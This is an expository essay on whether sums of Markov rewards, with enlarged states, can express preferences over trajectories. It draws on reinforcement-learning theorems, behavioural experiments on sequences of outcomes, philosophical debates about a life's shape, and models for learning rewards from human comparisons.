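With discounting, the stock alone is enough only if multiplying every outcome by a power of γ leaves the agent's ranking unchanged. This holds when the goal is to reach a target, because c + R is at least 0 exactly when γ(c + R) is. It doesn't hold for exponential utility, so the agent with exponential utility of a discounted return also had to keep track of the time.

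The initial stock can specify the goal. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent on the Atari game Pong and changed its initial stock to make it finish with different chosen scores. Abel and Ho note that stock also helps express goals such as keeping a total within a given range. Pitis's remedy for objectives with different discount rates also keeps numbers in memory, one weight for each objective.

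Adding the running total to the state can let a reward make the right policy optimal without reproducing the whole preference ranking. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1. Its objective is its average return minus a penalty for variance. If the penalty is large, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure of Markov rewards here to temporal γ-indifference and say that a larger state overcomes it. A larger state does allow a reward that makes this policy optimal. But if the penalty is three times the variance, a sure return of 1 scores 1, a sure return of 0 scores 0, and an even chance of the two scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The mixture scores lower than both sure returns, which violates independence, so no reward can reproduce the whole ranking,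 whatever the state.

### Sets of acceptable policies

A Markov reward can make any single policy that picks one fixed action in each state optimal, so the dispute is about ranking policies. Skalse and Abate argue that rankings matter because an agent in a complicated environment will rarely find the best policy, and the reward should still lead it to the better of those it finds.

Abel and colleagues considered rankings that sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Suppose an agent alternates between two states whatever it does, and has the same two actions available in each. The acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. Under any Markov reward, a policy's value is a number for its action in the first state plus a number for its action in the second. As in the exchange test, the values of the two acceptable policies therefore add up to the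 same total as the values of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both be better than both unacceptable ones.

More generally, Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal set for some Markov reward only if it contains all the policies that choose from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. In the two-state example, each state has three possible lists, so 9 of the 15 nonempty sets of deterministic policies have such a reward. If acceptable policies must beat unacceptable ones but needn't be equally good, the number rises to 13. The two sets that still have no suitable reward are "take different actions" and "take the same action". With four states and three actions, only 7⁴ = 2,401 of more than 10²⁴ sets can be exactly the optimal set.

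The 2021 theorem is that some environments have inexpressible sets. Abel and Ho restate it as applying to every finite process, which is too strong, because in a process with a single state any nonempty set of actions can be the optimal one. Abel and colleagues also provide a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists in a given environment and constructs one if it does. In their experiments on small environments, a suitable reward existed less often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

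Recording the previous action in the state repairs the two-state example, because a reward of 1 for switching actions then makes only the two acceptable patterns of behaviour optimal. Bowling and colleagues credit a 2022 follow-up by Abel and others with a state construction that resolves the example.

Another possible repair is to use several rewards instead of more memory. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that a multidimensional Markov reward can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. If the agent visits each state once, we could give each of the two actions a separate reward of 1 and require an expected total of at least 1 for each reward. Among deterministic policies, only those that take both actions pass. But an agent that tosses a coin in each state also passes, although it takes the same action twice half the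 time. The version with memory excludes this agent because it rewards what happens on each trajectory.

A richer state description cannot repair Abel and colleagues' other counterexample. The only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the left state and action 1 in the right state, but an agent that starts on the left and follows it never reaches the right state. A policy that takes action 2 in both states therefore produces the same trajectory, and even a reward that depends on the entire history must give the two policies the same return. Bowling and colleagues rule out preferring one to the other by basing preferences between policies on the histories those policies produce, and *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* has an axiom that requires indifference in such cases.

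The demand is sometimes reasonable. A pool owner may want a lifeguard who would rescue a drowning swimmer, even if nobody ever gets into difficulty. If there is any chance of an accident, good and bad lifeguards produce different lotteries, and a reward for rescues can distinguish between them. A designer could also sometimes start the agent in the right-hand state during training. Both solutions change which trajectories can occur and leave the state's record of the past unchanged.

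### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate describe another kind of goal that memory can't capture. In a *modal task*, the reward depends on what is possible as well as on what happens. Their main example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which doesn't require the agent to return.

A robot may be in a building where the cellar door opens from both sides, or in one where the door locks behind it. Going down to the cellar is acceptable in the first building but not in the second, although the robot passes through the same states and takes the same actions in both. No reward based only on the trajectory can treat the two cases differently, even if it depends on everything the robot has done. The robot could discover the lock by trying to leave, but by then it would already be trapped.

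If the designer knows which building the robot is in, an ordinary Markov reward is enough, such as a penalty for entering the cellar of the second building. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has an equivalent Markov reward in each known environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task's dependence on the environment has no effect on how policies are ranked. They argue that writing a separate reward for each environment is unsatisfactory, because the designer would have to list every state the agent can't get back from, and the purpose of reinforcement learning is to let agents act in environments that nobody has fully described.

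Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's framework cannot represent preferences in which the transition probabilities affect how good a trajectory is, such as a preference for keeping the way back open. In their framework, these probabilities determine only which trajectories can occur. Adding "the way back is open" to the state would solve the problem, but the agent or designer has to discover whether this is true of the environment.

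Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the agent, while learning its main task, also learns how well it could do at a second task, returning to the start. The reward for each step of the main task is then multiplied by a number that is near 0 if the agent could not get back. They haven't tested the method, but it shows that a learning agent need not have a complete map in advance. They also give a practical reason for such goals. The real world may be more dangerous than the simulation a robot was trained in, so avoiding states from which it could quickly get into danger is safer than avoiding only the dangerous states themselves.

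### Does enlarging the state make the reward hypothesis empty?

Answering every counterexample by enlarging the state seems to make the reward hypothesis impossible to refute. For finite trajectories and preferences that satisfy the VNM axioms, the telescoping construction always works, so the hypothesis holds trivially, as Bowling and colleagues accept.

The objection is right about the claim that some state description will work, because that claim already follows from the VNM axioms for preferences over trajectories. But a claim that limits the memory can be false. One extra bit is enough for the traveller who wants one treat per trip, while no finite memory is enough for the tourist who wants equal numbers of museum and beach days. A defender of the hypothesis also can't choose the required memory to suit the argument, because the preferences determine which pasts can share a state.

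The question is also substantive if the state is fixed before anyone considers the preferences. A robot's sensors and memory may determine what it can distinguish, and its designer needs to know whether a sum of rewards over those states can express the goal. The exchange test can show what the state is missing. If two pasts lead to the same state but the designer cares which of them comes before which of two futures, the state must include something that tells those pasts apart.

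## How people value sequences, and whether departures from additivity are mistakes

The travellers, farmers and tourists in the earlier examples are hypothetical, but experiments show that many real people don't value a sequence as the sum of its parts either. Some seem to want something a plain sum can't express, while others have misjudged what happened to them. The difference matters to anyone who trains a program on human choices, because the program should copy people's considered preferences but not their mistakes.

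### Dinners and weekends

In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners. Of the 86 per cent who preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, 80 per cent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when these students had to schedule both dinners, 57 per cent put the French one second. A weighted sum can't fit both majorities, because the first requires more weight on the earlier month and the second more weight on the later month.

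The pattern was the same when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner. Most people eat at home most nights, so "French in one month" and "French in one month, then home in two" describe almost the same pair of evenings. Someone whose choice depends on the description doesn't have a single ranking of trajectories. The axioms need such a ranking, and a richer state can't supply one.

Deadlines had a similar effect on 101 museum visitors who were scheduling the use of two dinner coupons. The median wait for the second dinner was 8 weeks with no deadline, 12 weeks with a four-month deadline and 26 weeks with a two-year deadline. A deadline only removes later dates, so it should never make someone with a fixed ranking of dates wait longer.

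A preference for improvement is easier to write as a sum of per-step rewards. If a person has a fixed number of weekends to fill and gives more weight to the later ones, her utility is a sum whose weights depend on time, so the state only needs to include the time. Not everyone wants improvement in everything, though. *Better is worse, worse is better* reports a classroom survey in which most students preferred 300 yuan in 26 weeks and 200 yuan in 52 weeks to the same amounts in the opposite order. One likely reason is that people can save money that arrives early.

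A preference for spreading pleasures out is harder to represent as a sum. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 51 museum visitors to plan five Saturday nights. With one French dinner and four dinners at home, 88 per cent preferred the French dinner on the third Saturday rather than the first. When a lobster dinner replaced the dinner at home on the fifth Saturday in both plans, 51 per cent preferred the French dinner on the first Saturday. At least 20 of the 51 must have switched from the third Saturday to the first. In a sum, even one with a different function for each Saturday, the lobster dinner adds the same amount to both plans, so it can't change which one ranks higher.

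These people's preferences also violate memorylessness, unless the state includes the date. Suppose a French dinner multiplies the value of everything after it by m, and a dinner at home multiplies it by h. The multiplier for the fifth Saturday is then m·h³ whether the French dinner comes first or third. The lobster again adds the same amount to both plans, so it can't explain the switch. If the multipliers can vary with the date, they can differ between the two plans, and a memoryless utility can fit the switch.

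Loewenstein and Prelec propose a formula for both motives. Let U be the total utility of n periods, and let

dₜ = (t/n)U − (u₁ + … + uₜ).

This is positive if the person has had less than an even share of the total by period t, so that better things are still to come. The value of the sequence is

U + βΣdₜ + σΣ|dₜ|,

where a positive β means that the person likes improvement and a negative σ means that she likes an even spread. If σ = 0, this is a weighted sum in which period t has weight 1 + β[t − (n + 1)/2]. The absolute values in the last term are what make the formula non-additive.

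To test the formula, 52 visitors rated 30 orderings of five weekends, of which one was very enjoyable, two were moderately enjoyable and two were boring. The estimated β was positive for 77 per cent of the visitors, and the estimated σ was negative for 67 per cent. The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.60 with the ratings, compared with 0.38 for a discounted sum that could favour later weekends and 0.08 for one that couldn't.

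But the formula does not explain the lobster result very well. The lobster can reverse the order only if −σ is greater than β, however good the lobster is. The average estimates were β = 0.28 and σ = −0.13, so a person with average tastes would not have switched.

A second study, with 57 visitors, tested whether changing one weekend from boring to very enjoyable affected the ranking of the other four. Changing the second, third, fourth or fifth weekend had a clear effect. The effect of changing the first was not significant, although Loewenstein and Prelec call it borderline (p < 0.14). Only this change tests memorylessness, because the first weekend is a shared past for the other four. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against additivity than against memorylessness.

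A preference for spreading utility evenly can be written as a sum of per-step rewards if the state includes enough information. If the person knows in advance which weekends she has to arrange, U is fixed, and the state needs to include only the date and the utility so far. If she doesn't know U, she can't yet tell whether an early weekend provided more than its share of the utility, so the state has to include more of the past.

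### A longer trial in cold water

Participants in these studies could see the whole sequence on the page, so they didn't have to remember anything. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) studied choices that do rely on memory. In one trial, 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied. When the students had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, as did 24 of 37 in a replication.

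The longer trial contains all the pain of the shorter one, plus 30 more seconds of pain in water at 15 °C. If those 30 seconds are worse than nothing, additivity implies that the longer trial is worse. Memorylessness implies the same, because the choice after the first minute is between those 30 seconds and a dry towel, and the minute both trials share shouldn't change which is better.

The students' judgements roughly followed the *peak-end rule*, under which people rate an episode by averaging its worst moment and its last. On a scale from 0 to 14, their average reported discomfort was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and it fell by about 2.7 during the long trial's extra 30 seconds. If the reading at 60 seconds was the worst, the rule gives a discomfort of about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17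 chose the long trial. The other 11 students split almost evenly between the two trials.

If the state recorded the worst moment so far and the latest moment, this rule could be written as a sum of Markov rewards. The extra 30 seconds of pain would then receive a reward of 8.4 − 7.0 = +1.4, so a machine with these rewards would prolong a painful procedure to end it gently.

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. None of the students mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and the researchers doubt that anyone would have refused a towel after 60 seconds. On average, the students said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was false. Most knew it had lasted longer but didn't use that knowledge when they chose. For Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), the idea that adding moments of misery makes an experience worse has "the force of a logical principle".

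The effect also appears outside cold-water experiments. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined many studies and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration. Scharbert et al. (2025) found that how happy people remember being can differ from how happy they were, by an amount that depends on how the question is framed.

Someone could still have a good reason to choose the longer trial. If a gentler memory makes a patient more willing to return for check-ups, the benefit comes in later steps, and an additive total that continues long enough will include it. The choice is a mistake only if the person wants less pain and wrongly believes that the longer trial provides it. One could test for this by showing people both records of their discomfort and asking again. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree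 in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, but that most who had been through both versions would choose the longer one. They leave open which choice a doctor should respect.

### Payments that rise and fall together

Neither experiment involved gambles, so neither could apply the exchange test directly. *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) came much closer, with real money and a representative sample of 413 Danish adults. Each person made 40 choices between two kinds of lottery over payments at two dates. One kind always paid a large amount at one date and a small amount at the other, and chance determined the order. The other paid either two large amounts or two small ones, so choosing between the two kinds at even chances is the exchange test.

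Andersen and colleagues estimated how curved the utility of a discounted total is, using other choices to separate this curvature from impatience and ordinary risk aversion. They raised the total to the power 1 − η, so η = 0 means a plain discounted sum. They estimated η at 0.32, significantly above zero. Suppose someone is paid at two dates, each payment is either 3,850 or 100 kroner, and there is no discounting. Their estimates imply that one large payment and one small one are worth as much as 1,520 kroner for certain at each date. An even chance of two large payments or two small ones is worth only about 1,210 kroner at each date.

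Aversion to correlation is evidence against additivity but not against memorylessness, because exponential utility of a total is memoryless and also produces this aversion. Andersen and colleagues estimated a power function, which isn't memoryless, but they chose it because economists commonly use it.

Saving could also explain the result. Suppose a person's utility is additive in what she *spends*, at √x per period, and she spreads her money evenly over two periods. An even chance of receiving either two payments of 100 or nothing gives her an expected utility of ½ × (√100 + √100) = 10. A single payment of 100 for certain gives her √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1. She is averse to correlated payments even though her utility is additive in spending. Adding her bank balance to the state would make this visible. Andersen and colleagues assume that their subjects couldn't freely shift the money between dates.

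Rohde and Yu measured the same attitude in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion* (2022) without assuming a formula for utility. They asked 256 students in Rotterdam to value lotteries that paid €5 or €10 at each of two dates. Depending on the lottery, the two payments were always identical, always different, or independent. The independent lottery is an even mixture of the other two, so by the VNM independence axiom its value must lie between theirs. Under the axiom, anyone who prefers different payments to independent ones must also prefer independent payments to identical ones.

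On average, the students disliked correlation. The gap between different and matching payments was 6 to 8 per cent of the value of the independent lottery. But individuals varied a great deal, and many were indifferent to correlation or liked it. At each pair of dates, only 32 to 42 per cent had the same attitude in both comparisons, so most students violated expected utility.

Rounding may explain some of these violations. The students compared each lottery with sure amounts spaced one euro apart, and the average effect was less than about a euro, so rounding can make a slight dislike look like indifference. It can't explain the 48 students who disliked correlation in one comparison and liked it in the other. Random error could explain them, because a mistake in valuing the independent lottery pushes the two comparisons in opposite directions.

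If an aversion to correlation obeys the VNM axioms, per-step rewards can represent it once the state records the first payment, but no state description can make them represent a real violation of independence. The aversion was about the same whether the instructions listed the payments date by date or sequence by sequence, unlike preferences over the order of dinners, which depended on how the options were described.

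### The shape of a life

Philosophers ask whether a sum is the right standard even for someone who remembers everything and makes no errors. The best-known argument against it comes from David Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time*. He imagines one life that begins in deprivation and rises to success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins in bliss and slides into misery. His argument has three premises:

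1. The two lives can contain equal amounts of well-being, moment matched to moment.
2. If the value of a life were the sum of its momentary well-being, two such lives would have to be equally good.
3. It is at least reasonable to think that the life that improves is better.

The value of a life therefore doesn't always equal that sum. Velleman doesn't need the third premise to be true of these particular lives. If well-being were additive by nature, the preference would be ruled out from the start, and he thinks it clearly isn't ruled out.

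One reply is that people secretly reject the first premise because they assume that joy and misery are more intense in adulthood. Velleman answers that people give a different reason, which is that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. He adds that on the additive view a happy childhood permanently raises the minimum value the life can have, but people who read about one in the opening chapters of a biography don't think this way.

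A preference for improvement could still be written as a sum that gives later years more weight. The philosopher Michael Slote explained a similar pair of examples this way, but Velleman disagrees. He suspects that a politician who knew nothing else about his life would be indifferent between ten successful years in his thirties and the same ten years in his fifties. The politician would care whether success came at the end of a long climb or just before a fall. Velleman also compares a politician who wins office after years of struggle with one who wins the lottery and retires. Both are better off than before, but only the election shows that the struggle was worthwhile.

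Someone who agrees with Velleman about this fails the exchange test. She prefers an even chance of "struggle, then election" or "easy years, then lottery win" to an even chance of "struggle, then lottery win" or "easy years, then election", because the struggle can turn out to be worthwhile only in the first gamble. A sum of per-step rewards could still represent this preference if the state recorded whether she had struggled for office and the reward for winning depended on it.

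This would give a sum of rewards without refuting Velleman. The reward would be the amount the election adds to the value of the politician's whole life, rather than how well off the politician is on election day. Velleman denies that dividing up a life's value tells us how well someone was doing at each moment, but not that the division is possible.

Some defenders of the sum reject the third premise. A later work with the same title, *Well-Being and Time*, holds that no period of life inherently counts for less than another, and that a life's story matters only when it affects experience. Others accept the preference but assign the value to particular times. John Broome, whose default theory is that the value of a life is the sum of its well-being at each time, suggests that finishing a project can retroactively make the earlier work on it good for the person. Cullity (2005), in a review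 of Broome's *Weighing Lives*, objects that Nelson Mandela's triumph over adversity would then have made prison good for him at the time. The yearly values then seem to be derived from the value of the whole life.

What explains the preference is also disputed. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, treats this as an open question whose answer determines what the preference implies about well-being. *When the Shape of a Life Matters* distinguishes two senses of "shape" and argues that only shape in one of these senses can be good for a person at particular moments. A preference that people still hold after this much argument isn't an error of memory, and a designer who uses a plain sum of rewards is taking a side in the dispute.

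### Longer lives and separate times

In *The value of living longer*, Broome also objects to valuing times separately, but his objection concerns populations. *Separability of times*, as he defines it, requires that people's well-being at each time can be valued without looking at other times, and that those values together determine the value of the whole. He then compares two histories of a country. In both, exactly two people are alive at every moment and everyone always has the same level of well-being, but in one history people live twice as long. The histories are equally good at each moment, so if times were separable, they would be equally good overall. Broome thinks the history with longer lives is better, so he concludes that times are not separable.

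Broome's opponent, whom he calls a "separatist", can accept that the histories are equally good. On this view, only the amount of well-being matters, not whether a year belongs to an old life or a new one. Broome grants that some theories of personal identity might support this view, but he rejects it as implausible.

Another reply is to spread the value of a long life over its moments, such as by counting life expectancy as part of a person's health each year. Broome calls this "dispersing" the value, and he objects that an arbitrary division is useless because we have to know the total first. The telescoping construction has the same weakness, since it computes each reward from a utility we must already know.

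Broome's theory in *Weighing Lives* nevertheless leads to a plain sum that isn't arbitrary. As Cullity describes it, the value of a population is the total, over all lives, of lifetime well-being minus a fixed "neutral level" c. Since lifetime well-being is a sum over times, this total equals everyone's well-being added up over all times, minus c for each life. It can be written as a sum of per-step rewards, each equal to everyone's well-being at that step minus c for each birth at that step.

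For example, suppose that each person has 5 units of well-being a year and c is 100. Two people are alive at any time, so over 80 years both histories contain 2 × 5 × 80 = 800 units of well-being. One history consists of two 80-year lives, so its value is 800 − 2 × 100 = 600. The other consists of four 40-year lives, so its value is 800 − 4 × 100 = 400. A snapshot includes only who is alive at one moment, while a transition also includes the replacement of one person by another. Broome's example therefore rules out sums over snapshots but not sums over transitions.

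### Learning rewards from comparisons

Designers often can't write down the rewards they want, so they estimate them from people's choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which was better. Such clips are *segments*, or pieces of trajectories. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards in two segments, the usual model says that a person chooses the first with probability

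1/(1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))).

If two trajectories have equal sums, each is chosen with probability one half. If one sum is higher by 1, that trajectory is chosen with probability of about 0.73. The program then searches for rewards that make the observed choices as likely as possible.

This model treats every departure from additivity as information about rewards. To fit the 22 to 10 majority in the cold-water choices, it would give the extra 30 seconds of pain a reward of ln(22/10) ≈ +0.79. A more flexible model with a memory for peaks and endings would predict the choices better, but it would still mistakenly rate the trial with the extra pain as better. Predicting people's choices more accurately is therefore not enough to show that a program has learned what they want.

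Using segments of equal length avoids that comparison, but then we can't tell from the choices whether the program has added a constant to every reward. Such a constant can change the agent's preferences.

Equal sums can also hide a difference that is obvious to anyone watching. Suppose each step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal ten steps away. Three steps towards the goal and three steps away from it both have a total of −3, so the usual model predicts indifference. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, propose that people judge a segment by its *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. Without chance,

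regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

where V(s) is the best total obtainable from state s.

| Segment | Sum of rewards | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps towards the goal | −3 | −7 | −10 − (−10) = 0 |
| Three steps away from it | −3 | −13 | −10 − (−16) = 6 |

Knox and colleagues compared regret and summed reward as models of the choices made by people who had learned the rules of a simple delivery game, and regret predicted those choices better. They also proved that an unlimited number of choices based on regret would identify rewards equivalent to the true ones, while the same number based on summed rewards sometimes would not.

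Regret is also a sum over steps, so this result doesn't count against additivity. Negative regret is the total reward after potential-based shaping with φ = V. People in the experiment may well have had additive preferences over whole games and judged each segment partly by the position it left the agent in.

If people judge by regret but the program models their judgments as based on summed rewards, it will learn the shaped rewards instead of the original ones. In a 2023 follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox and colleagues found that this does little harm if the designer avoids one pitfall.

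The way people compare segments can be changed. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) tested three methods for bringing people's choices closer to the model a program assumes. They showed people the relevant sums or regrets, trained them to use one of the models, or reworded the question. All three methods had significant effects. A designer can therefore ask for the kind of judgement the program expects, but choices collected without these methods may mix several kinds.

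### Judging what happened or what could have happened

When outcomes are uncertain, the regret model compares the expected results of actions, so it can assign high regret to a risky action that turned out well. Suppose that overtaking on a blind bend has a reward of 1 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it causes a crash, which happens 1 per cent of the time. In a clip where the driver gets home safely, the total reward is 1 for overtaking and 0 for waiting. But the expected value of overtaking is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so its regret is 9.01.

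Pitis objects to preferences over trajectories because the value of a trajectory can depend on what else might have happened. Suppose someone values the same safe drive home less when there was a risk of oncoming traffic than when the other lane was closed. Under the VNM axioms, a prize has the same utility in every lottery, so this person's preferences over trajectories violate them. Ranking prospects, which include the risk, avoids this problem.

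Prospects are much harder to show people than clips, which take seconds to watch, because a prospect contains everything that might follow from a policy. Showing several runs of the same policy helps only with events that are fairly common. If each run has a 1 per cent chance of a crash, someone who watches 20 runs has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing one. Telling people the probabilities is more efficient, but when Rohde and Yu did that with lotteries of at most four outcomes, most of their subjects still gave answers that violate expected utility.

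A designer can also keep using trajectories and include the risk in the state. If each clip displays the estimated chance of a crash at every step, two drives with different risks are different trajectories, and a judge can penalise the risk even when there is no crash. But a reward that penalises both the risk and the crash counts the same danger twice. The designer also needs a source for the estimate, and the people judging the clips can't tell if it is wrong.
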